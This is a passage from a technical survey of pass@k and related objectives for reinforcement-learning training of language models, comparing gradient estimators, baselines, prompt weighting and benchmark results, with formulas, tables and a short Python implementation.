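$$w_{\text{correct}} = \frac{k}{n}\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = 0$$

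With the same eight rollouts, the toy model's standard deviation drops to 0.14, about a third of the plain method's. Walder and Karkhanis made a similar comparison on a one-dimensional problem with graded rewards. They ran each of six gradient estimators 10,000 times, and this estimator had the lowest variance. They used it in all their language-model experiments.

The benefit shrinks as k approaches n, because there are fewer groups to average over. At k = n there is one group, and the method is the same as that of Tang and colleagues. The noise from having few groups can hurt results more than training for a different k from the one used in evaluation. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on the MATH problems with 16 rollouts per problem. Training for pass@16 gave a pass@16 of 44.8% on the test set, while training for pass@8 gave 48.4%.

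Zhang and colleagues reached the same weights from the other direction. Their method, RSPO (Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization), starts from the formula for pass@k and differentiates it. The terms that tie one answer's gradient to another's cancel, and what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

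Wrong answers have r = 0, so they get no credit from correct answers in the same group. The trainer still has to estimate (1 − p)³ from the rollouts. Substituting the observed rate of 2/8 for p gives a biased estimate of 0.42. The unbiased estimate leaves out the correct rollout whose weight is being computed and uses the fraction of the 35 possible trios among the other seven that are entirely wrong. That fraction is 20/35 = 0.57, and multiplying it by k/n gives 0.286 again.

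They advise sampling at least n = 2k rollouts. With k fixed at 4, they tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem. Accuracy generally rose with n and was lowest at n = 4, where each correct answer gets either full weight or none. Runs with more rollouts also used more compute, so the better estimator explains only part of the improvement.

### Scaling the group reward as GRPO does

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (August 2025), Chen, Qin and colleagues kept GRPO's normalisation but changed what it applies to. They went through three versions.

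"Full sampling" adds a GRPO step to the plain method. The trainer splits the rollouts into groups of k and takes each group's best reward. It then subtracts the mean over groups, divides by the standard deviation over groups, and gives the resulting advantage to every rollout in the group. In the divisors of 360 example, there are two groups. With probability 4/7, each contains a correct rollout, so both score 1 and there is no update. Otherwise, one group contains both correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and the other contains four wrong ones. Every rollout in the first group gets +1, including the two wrong ones, which are rewarded only because they share a group with correct rollouts. Every rollout in the other group gets −1.

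More groups would even this out, but each would require k more rollouts. "Bootstrap sampling" gets extra groups from the same rollouts. The trainer draws k different rollouts from the pool to form a group, puts them back, and repeats until there are as many groups as rollouts. A rollout's advantage is the sum of its advantages in all the groups that include it. With 32 rollouts, this did better than full sampling with 32. It also came close in pass@k to full sampling with 128 rollouts, which yields the same number of groups from four times as many rollouts.

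The last version does away with drawing groups and computes the advantages as if the trainer had used every possible one. The mean group reward is the familiar pass@k estimate, here 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. Group rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is √(0.786 × 0.214) = 0.410. A successful group has an advantage of (1 − 0.786)/0.410 = +0.52, and a failed one has −1.91. Correct rollouts belong only to successful groups and get +0.52. A wrong rollout belongs to 25 successful groups and 10 failed ones, which average out to −0.17. Writing R̄ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of the group rewards, the formulas are

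$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[1-\bar R-\binom{n-c-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}\right]$$

GRPO gives the same rollouts +1.73 and −0.58. In both cases, each correct answer gets three times the weight of a wrong one, with the opposite sign, because the eight advantages add up to zero and there are three times as many wrong answers. On a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the new advantages therefore point in the same direction as GRPO's and differ only in size, which changes how much each prompt counts in the batch.

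The difference is clearest on prompts the model already does well on. If six of the eight rollouts are correct, only two are wrong, so every group of four contains at least one correct rollout.

| Weights for n = 8, k = 4 | Two correct: right answers | Two correct: wrong answers | Six correct: right answers | Six correct: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
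| All groups, no baseline | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| All groups, best-of-others baseline | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All groups, scaled as in GRPO | +0.52 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO keeps pushing hard against the two wrong answers. Both of the pass@4 methods with a baseline leave the model alone. Without a baseline, PKPO's raw weights raise all eight rollouts equally, which is pure noise. (In the scaled version the standard deviation is also zero when every group succeeds, so the code has to guard against dividing by it.)

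As in GRPO, dividing by σ biases the estimate of the gradient.

### Weights that average to zero

In June 2026 Takashiro and colleagues objected to the best-of-others baseline. An advantage should measure how much better an answer did than the model's answers usually do, so it should average zero over many samples. But this baseline never produces a negative weight. The weights of 0.286 and 0 add up to 0.57 over the eight rollouts, so they overstate how good the sampled answers were. This doesn't bias the expected gradient, but it adds avoidable noise to the gradient estimate. Takashiro and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that a baseline set too low can draw a policy towards inferior actions. The same objection applies to RSPO and to the unbiased method of Tang and colleagues.

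The obvious fix, subtracting the average weight of the other seven rollouts, leaves the estimator biased. Those seven weights come from groups that include the eighth rollout, so the baseline depends on the answer it applies to. In a simulated slot-machine problem, Takashiro and colleagues increased the number of batches they averaged over from a thousand to a million. This estimator's error stayed about the same, while the errors of the unbiased estimators kept shrinking.

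Their solution is the "leave-two-out" baseline. The trainer removes the rollout from the pool, recomputes the weights of the remaining seven, and subtracts their average. This requires k to be at most n − 1. They call the resulting training method MaxPO.

The corrected advantage of a rollout is u − v, where u is the average best reward over all groups of k that contain the rollout, and v is the average over all groups of k that do not. In the example with the divisors of 360, every group that contains a given correct rollout succeeds, as do 20 of the 35 groups without it, so its advantage is 1 − 0.571 = 0.43. For a wrong rollout, 25 of the 35 groups with it succeed and 30 of the 35 without it, so its advantage is −0.14. The advantages of the two correct and six wrong rollouts sum to zero.

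On the table's scale, which includes the factor k/n, the weights are 0.214 for a correct rollout and −0.071 for a wrong one. An even shorter way to get a rollout's weight is to estimate pass@4 from all eight rollouts and subtract the estimate made without that rollout. The estimate from all eight is 0.786. Removing one correct rollout lowers it to 0.571, and removing one wrong rollout raises it to 0.857.

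Takashiro and colleagues also show that the closed-form advantages of Chen and colleagues equal u − v times a constant, divided by σ. Those advantages already averaged zero, so the objection does not apply to them, and the correction is less novel than it first appears. MaxPO's contribution is a version without the biased scaling. Walder and Karkhanis had proposed a second baseline, computed from groups that exclude the rollout, but it subtracts slightly too much. When six of the eight rollouts are correct, it gives every rollout a weight of −0.071.

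Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, see RSPO's lack of negative weights as a strength, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and pushing it down can make the gradient explode. This is a real risk in unrestricted training, but clipping reduces it.

The language-model results favour zero-mean weights. Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with eight rollouts per problem and k = 2, once with PKPO's weights and once with the corrected ones. These are their averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

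| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@1 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 69.3 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| PKPO | 37.2 | 70.6 | 20.1 | 63.5 |
| MaxPO | 39.9 | 74.3 | 21.8 | 65.0 |

The correction improved on PKPO in both pass@1 and pass@256, and recovered most of the pass@1 accuracy that PKPO had lost relative to GRPO. The averages are reported without their spread across runs, so the 1.5-point gain in pass@256 on Llama is weak evidence by itself. The 3.7-point gain on Qwen is less likely to be due to chance.

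The proposed reason for the improvement is less noise, and some direct evidence supports it. Takashiro and colleagues estimated the gradient's variance on Llama from running averages the optimizer already keeps. Over three runs, the variance at the end of training was 77% lower with the correction than with PKPO. But by then the two methods had produced different models, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the estimators.

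Centring the weights reduces noise in some settings and increases it in others. In the toy model with eight rollouts, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.11 when k = 2, but raises it from 0.14 to 0.18 when k = 4. This fits the slot-machine simulations, where the benefit grew with the number of possible actions and was largest when k was moderate compared with n. As k gets close to n, few groups remain once two rollouts are excluded, so the baseline becomes noisy. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, which favours centring. But the benchmark results above use k = 2, and the gains may not be as large when k is close to n.

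### Graded rewards

The formulas so far rely on counting right and wrong answers. When rewards are graded, Walder and Karkhanis sort the rollouts from worst to best, g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ. The i-th rollout is the best of a group exactly when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 below it, so max@k has the unbiased estimate

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i$$

Suppose eight programs pass 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90% of their unit tests. The best program has the highest score in 35 of the 70 possible groups of four, the second best in 20, and the next three in 10, 4 and 1. The three worst never have the highest score. Averaging the highest score over all 70 groups gives a max@4 estimate of 0.72, while the mean score of a single program is 0.375.

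The gradient weights follow from the same kind of count. A rollout's raw weight adds up the best reward in every group that contains it:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i + \sum_{j>i}\binom{j-2}{k-2}\,g_j\right]$$

The first term covers the groups that rollout i leads itself, and the sum covers the groups in which a better rollout j leads. Here are the weights for the eight programs under the three treatments:

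| Share of tests passed | No baseline | Best-of-others baseline | Zero-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 0.364 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.021 | −0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.007 | −0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.001 | −0.034 |
| 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.343 | 0 | −0.034 |

The first column shows hitchhiking, since a program that fails every test gets three-quarters of the best program's weight. The last column shows how narrowly max@4 concentrates reward. Ordinary training would reinforce the program that passes half its tests because it is above average, but zero-mean max@4 training makes that program less likely because a group of four does better on average without it.

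RSPO's formula for graded rewards is algebraically equivalent to the one in the best-of-others column. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a reward that scores correct answers between 0.5 and 1, depending on how short they are, and report the same pattern of results as for pass@k.

### Code and cost

The zero-mean weights take only a few lines of Python, for graded rewards as well as for 0 and 1:

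```python
from math import comb

def best_of_k(rewards, k):
    # average best reward over all groups of size k
    g = sorted(rewards)
    total = sum(comb(i, k - 1) * g[i] for i in range(len(g)))
    return total / comb(len(g), k)

def weights(rewards, k):
    # needs k < len(rewards)
    everyone = best_of_k(rewards, k)
    return [everyone - best_of_k(rewards[:i] + rewards[i+1:], k)
            for i in range(len(rewards))]
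```

Python counts positions from 0, so `comb(i, k - 1)` is the binomial coefficient from the sorted formula. With k = 1, the function returns each reward minus the mean of the others, divided by n, which is ordinary training with a leave-one-out baseline. Each rollout's weight replaces the advantage A in the clipped loss. The trainer sums the weighted gradients over the rollouts, or multiplies the weights by n first if it averages the gradients instead.

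Counting groups instead of listing them makes the calculation feasible, since 64 rollouts and k = 8 give about 4.4 billion groups per prompt. Walder and Karkhanis show that computing their weights takes on the order of k + n log n operations, mostly for sorting. The function above is slower because it sorts again for every rollout. Takashiro and colleagues give a version that needs about n² operations and suits a graphics processor. These differences matter little because generating the rollouts takes far more computation; for 64 rollouts, n² is only 4,096. Numerical overflow is a bigger problem because binomial coefficients get very large. In ordinary floating-point code, it is safer to compute their ratio as a running product of small fractions, as Zhang and colleagues do.

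The choice of baseline also affects how much computation the update takes. Zhang and colleagues drop every rollout with zero weight before computing gradients. If two of eight rollouts are correct, they process only those two, whereas zero-mean weights would require processing all eight.

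## What a pass@k objective rewards, and what it leaves out

The estimators above all aim at the gradient of pass@k. For a single prompt, the model's parameters affect pass@k only through the success probability p, so this gradient is the slope given earlier times the gradient of p:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary training follows ∇p, the gradient of the chance p that one sample is correct. Training for pass@k on one prompt moves the parameters in the same direction but multiplies the step by k(1 − p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who credit the result to Mahdavi and colleagues, point out that (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that k − 1 other samples all fail. A correct answer therefore counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group fails.

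For a prompt the model solves with probability p, the pass@k gradient is the single-sample gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at p = 0.05, about 1 at p = 0.26, 0.06 at p = 0.5, and less than 0.000001 at p = 0.9. Pass@8 training therefore gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves and almost none to those it usually solves.

The formula doesn't account for how the model reaches a correct answer. Suppose two models are asked to count the divisors of 360, and each is right in half of its answers. The first factorises in all of its correct answers, while the second factorises in half of them and lists the divisors in pairs in the rest. Both models have p = 0.5 and a pass@8 of 99.6%, so they score equally under the objective.

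### How reweighting can preserve variety

An objective that is indifferent to variety can still affect it. Take a toy model with three possible answers to a prompt, each with its own adjustable score: a common correct solution with probability 0.20, a rarer correct solution with 0.10, and a wrong answer with 0.70. Following the exact gradient of p takes the model through these states:

| Success probability p | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
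|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common solution | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Rarer solution | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Pass@8 step, relative to an ordinary step | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0000008 | about 10⁻¹³ |

Pass@8 training goes through the same states as ordinary training because its update direction is the same at every point. Two models that have reached p = 0.9 on this prompt therefore have the same mix of solutions, whichever objective was used. But the rarer solution loses most of its probability between p = 0.75 and p = 0.99, and pass@8 training hardly gets that far because its steps at p = 0.75 are two thousand times smaller than ordinary ones. It protects the rarer solution much as early stopping would, except that the stopping point varies by prompt.

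Variety can also come from prompts that the model can't distinguish. Suppose approach A solves 75% of a set of prompts, approach B solves the other 25%, and the model can't distinguish the two groups. The best policy for pass@1 always uses A and solves 75%, while the best policy for pass@8 uses A 54% of the time and B 46%, and solves 99.7%. The weights produce this mixture. If the model used A almost exclusively, p would be near zero on the B prompts and their factor would be close to 8, while the factor on the A prompts would be close to zero, so training would push the model back towards B. The slot-machine argument for ReMax applies here too, except that the uncertainty comes from the model's inability to distinguish prompts. Once the model can recognise which approach a prompt needs, the incentive to mix disappears.

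### The case for keeping pass@k as a diagnostic

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, starts from the same formula and concludes that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no new experiments.

When the model almost never solves a prompt, the factor is close to its maximum of k, but it multiplies a gradient that the trainer has to estimate from samples. If every sample fails, the estimate is zero, and multiplying it by the factor leaves it at zero. Yu is right about this, so pass@k training cannot find a solution the model never samples. But ordinary training and GRPO also get no gradient from a group in which every sample fails. To learn from such a group, the trainer has to change the reward, as Yuan and colleagues did when they gave every wrong answer −1.

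Pass@k training and ordinary training differ when a rare success turns up. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time. With k = 8 and the best-of-others baseline, a lone correct answer among 16 gets a weight of 0.5, while each correct answer in a group with eight correct gets 0.0006. Ordinary training with a leave-one-out baseline gives the lone success only about twice the weight of each of the eight. So pass@k training does provide a signal on hard prompts, as long as the model solves them occasionally.

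At the other extreme, the factor vanishes as p approaches 1, so according to Yu, training no longer pushes the model to improve or explore further. The mathematics is again correct, but whether this is a defect depends on how people will use the model. A prompt with p = 0.5 has a pass@8 of 99.6%, yet someone who asks for a single answer gets a wrong one half the time. Pass@8 training stops far too soon for that user, but someone who can check eight answers would gain almost nothing from further training, which could also make the model lose rarer solutions.

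Yu also offers a proof that training concentrates on one solution. Suppose the model already finds one kind of correct solution and produces a second kind with probability below ε. The chance that k samples include the second kind is at most about kε, or 0.8% for ε = 0.001 and k = 8. Nearly every update therefore comes from the first kind and makes it more likely. As its probability approaches 1, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 closes.

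This proof has a gap because its update raises the log-probability of every sample with equal weight, omitting the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) that distinguishes pass@k training. With the factor included, the push towards the familiar solution weakens as p rises, as in the toy model. The objective never reverses the drift towards that solution, so unlimited training would probably still end there, but at p = 0.9 each step is less than a millionth of its ordinary size.

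Yu also describes the pass@k gradient as strictly collinear with the pass@1 gradient, and so as offering no distinct signal. That holds for a single prompt, but not in general for a batch of prompts. If two prompts with p = 0.05 and p = 0.5 have gradients of the same length at right angles, pass@1 training moves equally far along both, while pass@8 training moves 89 times as far along the harder prompt's gradient as along the other. The summed gradient then points in a different direction, and training can produce a different model. RLVR already samples a group for every prompt to compute its baseline, so the complaint that drawing k samples wastes computation once the model has settled on a solution also has little force.

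The rest of the critique still matters. Pass@k training requires the model to succeed occasionally, does little to improve single-answer accuracy on prompts the model already solves about half the time, and does not reward different solutions as such. Yu recommends training with methods that explicitly target diversity and monitoring the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k means that the model can reach the answer but does so unreliably.

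### A large gain on grid puzzles

The strongest evidence for the objective comes from an experiment by Walder and Karkhanis on ARC-AGI-1. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The experiment used an easy public subset, with 80% of the puzzles for training and 20% for testing, and 16 rollouts per puzzle. Each run continued until the share of training puzzles solved at least once had not changed for 1,000 steps. These are averages over three runs, in per cent:

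| | Gemma 2 9B: training puzzles ever solved | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B: training puzzles ever solved | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (k = 1) | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 87.2 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| Method of Tang and colleagues (k = 16) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
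| Entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

The standard errors are about 2 to 5 points, so the gap between k = 1 and k = 8 is too large to be due to chance. Pass@1 on the test puzzles also rose more than tenfold with Gemma, even though pass@8 training stops sharpening the model's answers to a puzzle early.

When the probability p that a single sample solves a puzzle is tiny, pass@8 is approximately 8p, so raising pass@8 is almost the same as raising pass@1. The two objectives then differ mainly in how they distribute updates across puzzles.

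A change of weights could matter this much because each success on a hard prompt makes further success more likely. The model has to sample a correct answer before training can reinforce it. In the toy model, the success probability p grows at a rate roughly proportional to p² while it is small, so a puzzle with half the success probability improves at a quarter of the speed. The pass@8 factor multiplies that speed by nearly eight. A higher learning rate would do the same, but it would also multiply the updates on the few puzzles the model already solves, and those updates narrow its answers.

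Puzzles also share skills, such as writing out a grid in the required format, so progress on one can help the model start solving others. A small difference in early progress could then determine whether a run improves rapidly or stalls at 12%.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Walder and Karkhanis suggest only that judging samples jointly helps more on harder tasks. Their table has no run with ordinary rewards and a higher learning rate, and no GRPO run, although GRPO already gives rare successes extra weight. Their k = 1 baseline subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

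The two remaining rows help to narrow down the cause. Tang and colleagues' method also targets pass@k, but here k equals the number of rollouts, so a puzzle contributes only when exactly one of its 16 rollouts is correct. It solved 22% of the training puzzles with Gemma. An objective that favours hard prompts was therefore not enough, and the trainer also needed an estimate of its gradient with tolerable noise. (The row also differs in k, so noise may not be the whole explanation.)

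The entropy bonus changes PPO's usual objective to also reward spread-out next-token probabilities. Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths and reported the best result for each model. With Gemma, the bonus doubled the share of training puzzles ever solved but barely changed pass@16 on the test puzzles. An entropy bonus makes all answers more varied, including wrong ones, and it doesn't make the model learn more from a rare success.

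Other teams have not seen gains of this size. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles and tested it on ARC-AGI-1, among other benchmarks. Pass@k training raised pass@1 from the 3.3% reached with ordinary training to 4.0%, and pass@k from 3.8% to 5.3%. The other experiment used only easy puzzles, which may explain much of the difference. Under either objective, the model learns nothing from a puzzle it never solves, which is the limit Yu describes.

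PKPO itself also did poorly in another team's experiments. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. PKPO reached 16.7% in pass@1 and 36.6% in pass@32, against 21.4% and 37.5% for GRPO. They say entropy collapsed quickly because PKPO lacks negative weights. Walder and Karkhanis had reported the opposite on the MATH problems, where entropy was higher with larger k. The jump from 12% to 84% is a real result, but it comes from one small set of puzzles and isn't a reliable guide to the gain on other tasks.

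### Tests of how pass@k training works

Chen and colleagues tested whether pass@k training helps because it rewards wrong answers that are grouped with a correct one, which might let the model learn from failed attempts. In ordinary training, they randomly marked 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong answers as correct. Pass@1 and pass@k both got worse, more so when more answers were mismarked, and kept falling as training continued.

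This makes it unlikely that rewarding wrong answers is useful in itself, which is consistent with the finding above that hitchhiking only adds noise. The test is harsher than hitchhiking, though. Random flips shrink the expected gradient without changing its direction, but GRPO's scaling makes individual flips harmful. If all 32 rollouts are wrong, the prompt should produce no update, but if one is marked correct by mistake, it gets an advantage of 5.6 and the model is strongly trained towards that wrong answer.

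Chen and colleagues also measured variety during training. On maze problems, they computed the share of distinct answers among the wrong ones. This share stayed about the same under ordinary training and rose under pass@k training. On logic puzzles, entropy fell to a low value under ordinary training, but under pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise around step 200. They conclude that the model learns to give diverse answers when it is unsure.

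The gradient formula contains no such reward for any single prompt. Both of the indirect routes described above could produce the pattern, since pass@k training stops updating the model on a solved prompt before one answer dominates, and it favours mixed strategies across prompts that the model can't tell apart. Distinct wrong answers are also weaker evidence than distinct correct ones. They show that the model keeps trying different things in a maze it can't solve, which helps it find a first solution, but not that it retains several solutions to a maze it can solve.

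A third measurement compared how hard training pushes on prompts of different difficulty, using the sum of the absolute values of all the advantages for each prompt as a rough measure. With 32 rollouts, GRPO pushes hardest when half are correct, and it pushes as hard at 25% accuracy as at 75%. For pass@k training, the paper reports a peak at 25% and a push that fades to zero as accuracy rises further. The paper describes this as pass@8 training, but its formula puts the peak at 25% for k = 4 and at about 13% for k = 8. With either value of k, training shifts towards harder prompts.

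To see which part of this curve matters, Chen and colleagues built two intermediate methods. Setting the advantages of easy prompts to zero in ordinary training improved results, but they still levelled off, though later. Methods whose advantages faded gradually towards zero at high accuracy kept improving. Moving the peak towards harder prompts made the improvement come sooner. When they moved the peak to one correct rollout out of 32, pass@k rose faster early in training, but pass@1 improved more slowly. They call these conclusions preliminary, but the conclusions agree with Yuan and colleagues' account of overtraining.

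### Choosing the weight on each prompt directly

If the effect of pass@k training comes from how it weights prompts, a trainer can also choose the weights directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a general recipe. Pick an increasing function F and maximise the average of F(p), which they call a surrogate reward. Its gradient on one prompt is F′(p)∇p, so the slope of F is the weight. In practice, the trainer replaces p with the observed success rate p̂ and multiplies each GRPO advantage by

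$$F'(\hat p)\,\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

The square root cancels GRPO's own scaling, which by itself gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p). The recipe can also be used to find the function that an existing method maximizes. For the closed-form advantages of Chen and colleagues, that function is (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k) when the number of rollouts is large.

Another common adjustment multiplies GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂, so easy prompts count for less. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this maximizes arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). The added term is largest at p = 0.5, so they interpret it as a regulariser that encourages the model to keep some probability on answers the verifier currently rejects. They also show that the adjustment is effectively equivalent to a scheme, used to train the language model Kimi k1.5, that samples hard problems more often.

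Only the relative weights matter much, because adjusting the learning rate can offset an overall factor. The table therefore divides each objective's weights by its weight on a prompt the model solves half the time. The last three rows are for objectives explained below, and the GRPO-scaled rows assume many rollouts.

| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
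| GRPO | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| GRPO with advantages times 1 − p̂ | 9.9 | 4.4 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Pass@8 | 119 | 89 | 0.00001 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Pass@8, scaled as in GRPO | 28 | 12 | 0.008 | 0.000008 |
| Log-likelihood | 50 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Risk-sensitive, β = 2 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

GRPO stands out because its weight rises again on prompts that are almost fully solved. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this rise may contribute to narrowing when the training set contains many easy prompts, but does not test this.

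#### Maximum likelihood

The same paper proposes maximizing the average logarithm of p. Image classifiers and language models in pretraining already learn this way, by maximizing the log-probability of the correct label or the next word. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so a prompt with p = 0.01 gets 50 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. The objective is closely related to pass@k, because

$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \ln p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

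Maximizing ln p trains for pass@k at every k at once, with weight 1/k. Ordinary training optimizes only pass@1.

A finite group of rollouts can't estimate the whole sum. The paper's method, MaxRL, averages ∇log π over only the correct rollouts, dividing by their number instead of by all n rollouts as ordinary training does. This is an unbiased estimate of the sum's first n terms. The version used in practice subtracts a baseline and skips groups with no correct answer, so it estimates only the first n − 1 terms. Its advantages are (r − p̂)/p̂. For the eight rollouts on the divisors of 360, each of the two correct answers gets +3 and each wrong one −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Sampling more rollouts normally only reduces noise, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to ln p.

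In a maze task with a million training mazes, a small model trained by MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze had higher pass@k at every k than one trained with a plain leave-one-out baseline and 128 rollouts. MaxRL with 16 rollouts also beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same school math problems for up to 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and its pass@k fell far below the starting model's. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook GRPO in pass@1 after about 30 epochs, and its pass@k stayed above the starting model's for much of the run.

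The largest runs compared MaxRL with GRPO by training Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. Its pass@k was higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL.

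These results complicate Chen and colleagues' explanation, which attributes much of the benefit to advantages that fade to zero on easy prompts. MaxRL's weight at p = 0.99 is still half of its weight at p = 0.5, yet the models kept their range. Perhaps it is enough to weight easy prompts much less than hard ones, without dropping them. If so, a trainer can protect pass@k without giving up on single-answer accuracy at p = 0.5, which answers one of Yu's objections to pass@k as an objective. MaxRL's derivation assumes rewards of 0 and 1 and does not extend directly to graded ones. The paper also leaves to future work training that reuses rollouts for several updates.

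#### Risk-sensitive training

Jiang and colleagues borrow an objective from the study of decisions under risk:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

This objective approaches the mean reward as β approaches zero and the maximum reward as β grows. Each rollout's advantage is (1/β)(e^{βr}/m − 1), where r is its reward and m is the group's average of e^{βr}. With β = 2 and two correct rollouts out of eight, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.92, compared with 0.75 when the trainer only subtracts the mean reward. With six correct out of eight, it gets 0.14 instead of 0.25.

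With rewards of 0 and 1, the weight on a prompt is

$$\frac{e^\beta-1}{\beta\,\left[1+p\,(e^\beta-1)\right]}$$

For large β, this is approximately 1/(βp), which is the log-likelihood weight up to a constant factor. The risk-sensitive and maximum-likelihood families therefore both interpolate between pass@1 and ln p, MaxRL by changing the number of rollouts and risk-sensitive training by changing β. Risk-sensitive training also accepts graded rewards.

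To show why this might help, Jiang and colleagues built a slot machine with 100 arms, where the best arm gives a reward of 1.0 and a decoy gives 0.6. They started the policy tightly concentrated around the decoy. Ordinary training stayed there, while training with β of 4 or more found the best arm. They also prove that an ordinary update can lower the probability of the best action when a mediocre action has an above-average reward, and that a large enough β prevents this. Too large a β slows learning. The demonstration depends on graded rewards. A verifier that marks answers only right or wrong gives no answer a reward of 0.6, so this problem does not arise among the finished answers to one prompt. On mathematics problems, any benefit must come from how prompts are weighted.

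There the gains were moderate. Across five models and several training sets, pass@32 was on average about 4 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@1 was about the same or up to 3 points higher. For one 7B model, a direct comparison with two pass@k methods shows the trade-off between objectives. These are averages over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all trained on the same data:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
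|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Pass@k gradient, as implemented by Mahdavi and colleagues | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Pass@k training, as in Chen and colleagues | 26.3 | 49.8 |
| Risk-sensitive, as in Jiang and colleagues | 28.6 | 48.3 |

The pass@k methods, which drop easy prompts, scored highest in pass@32. The risk-sensitive method keeps some weight on them and scored highest in pass@1. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. The risk-sensitive method also did not always restore the base model's range. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the base model still scored higher at the largest k, which went up to 1,024.

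The reweighting helped on some problems that GRPO's model never solved, but made the model slightly less reliable on some that GRPO's model always solved. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem from the 7B model after GRPO and after risk-sensitive training. Of the problems that GRPO's model never solved, the risk-sensitive model solved 8% at least once, with success rates up to 40%, while 3% moved the other way. Of the problems that GRPO's model always solved, 3% fell to success rates between 60% and 100%, while 1% moved the other way.

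## Slowing the loss of entropy during training

The methods in the previous section change how much each prompt contributes to the training update. Other methods adjust the updates on individual tokens to slow the fall in entropy that usually accompanies RLVR. These methods differ in which tokens they target, so it helps to know first which updates reduce entropy.

### Why entropy falls

If an update changes the scores z(v) behind the next-token probabilities π(v) by Δz(v), the entropy H changes, to a first approximation, by

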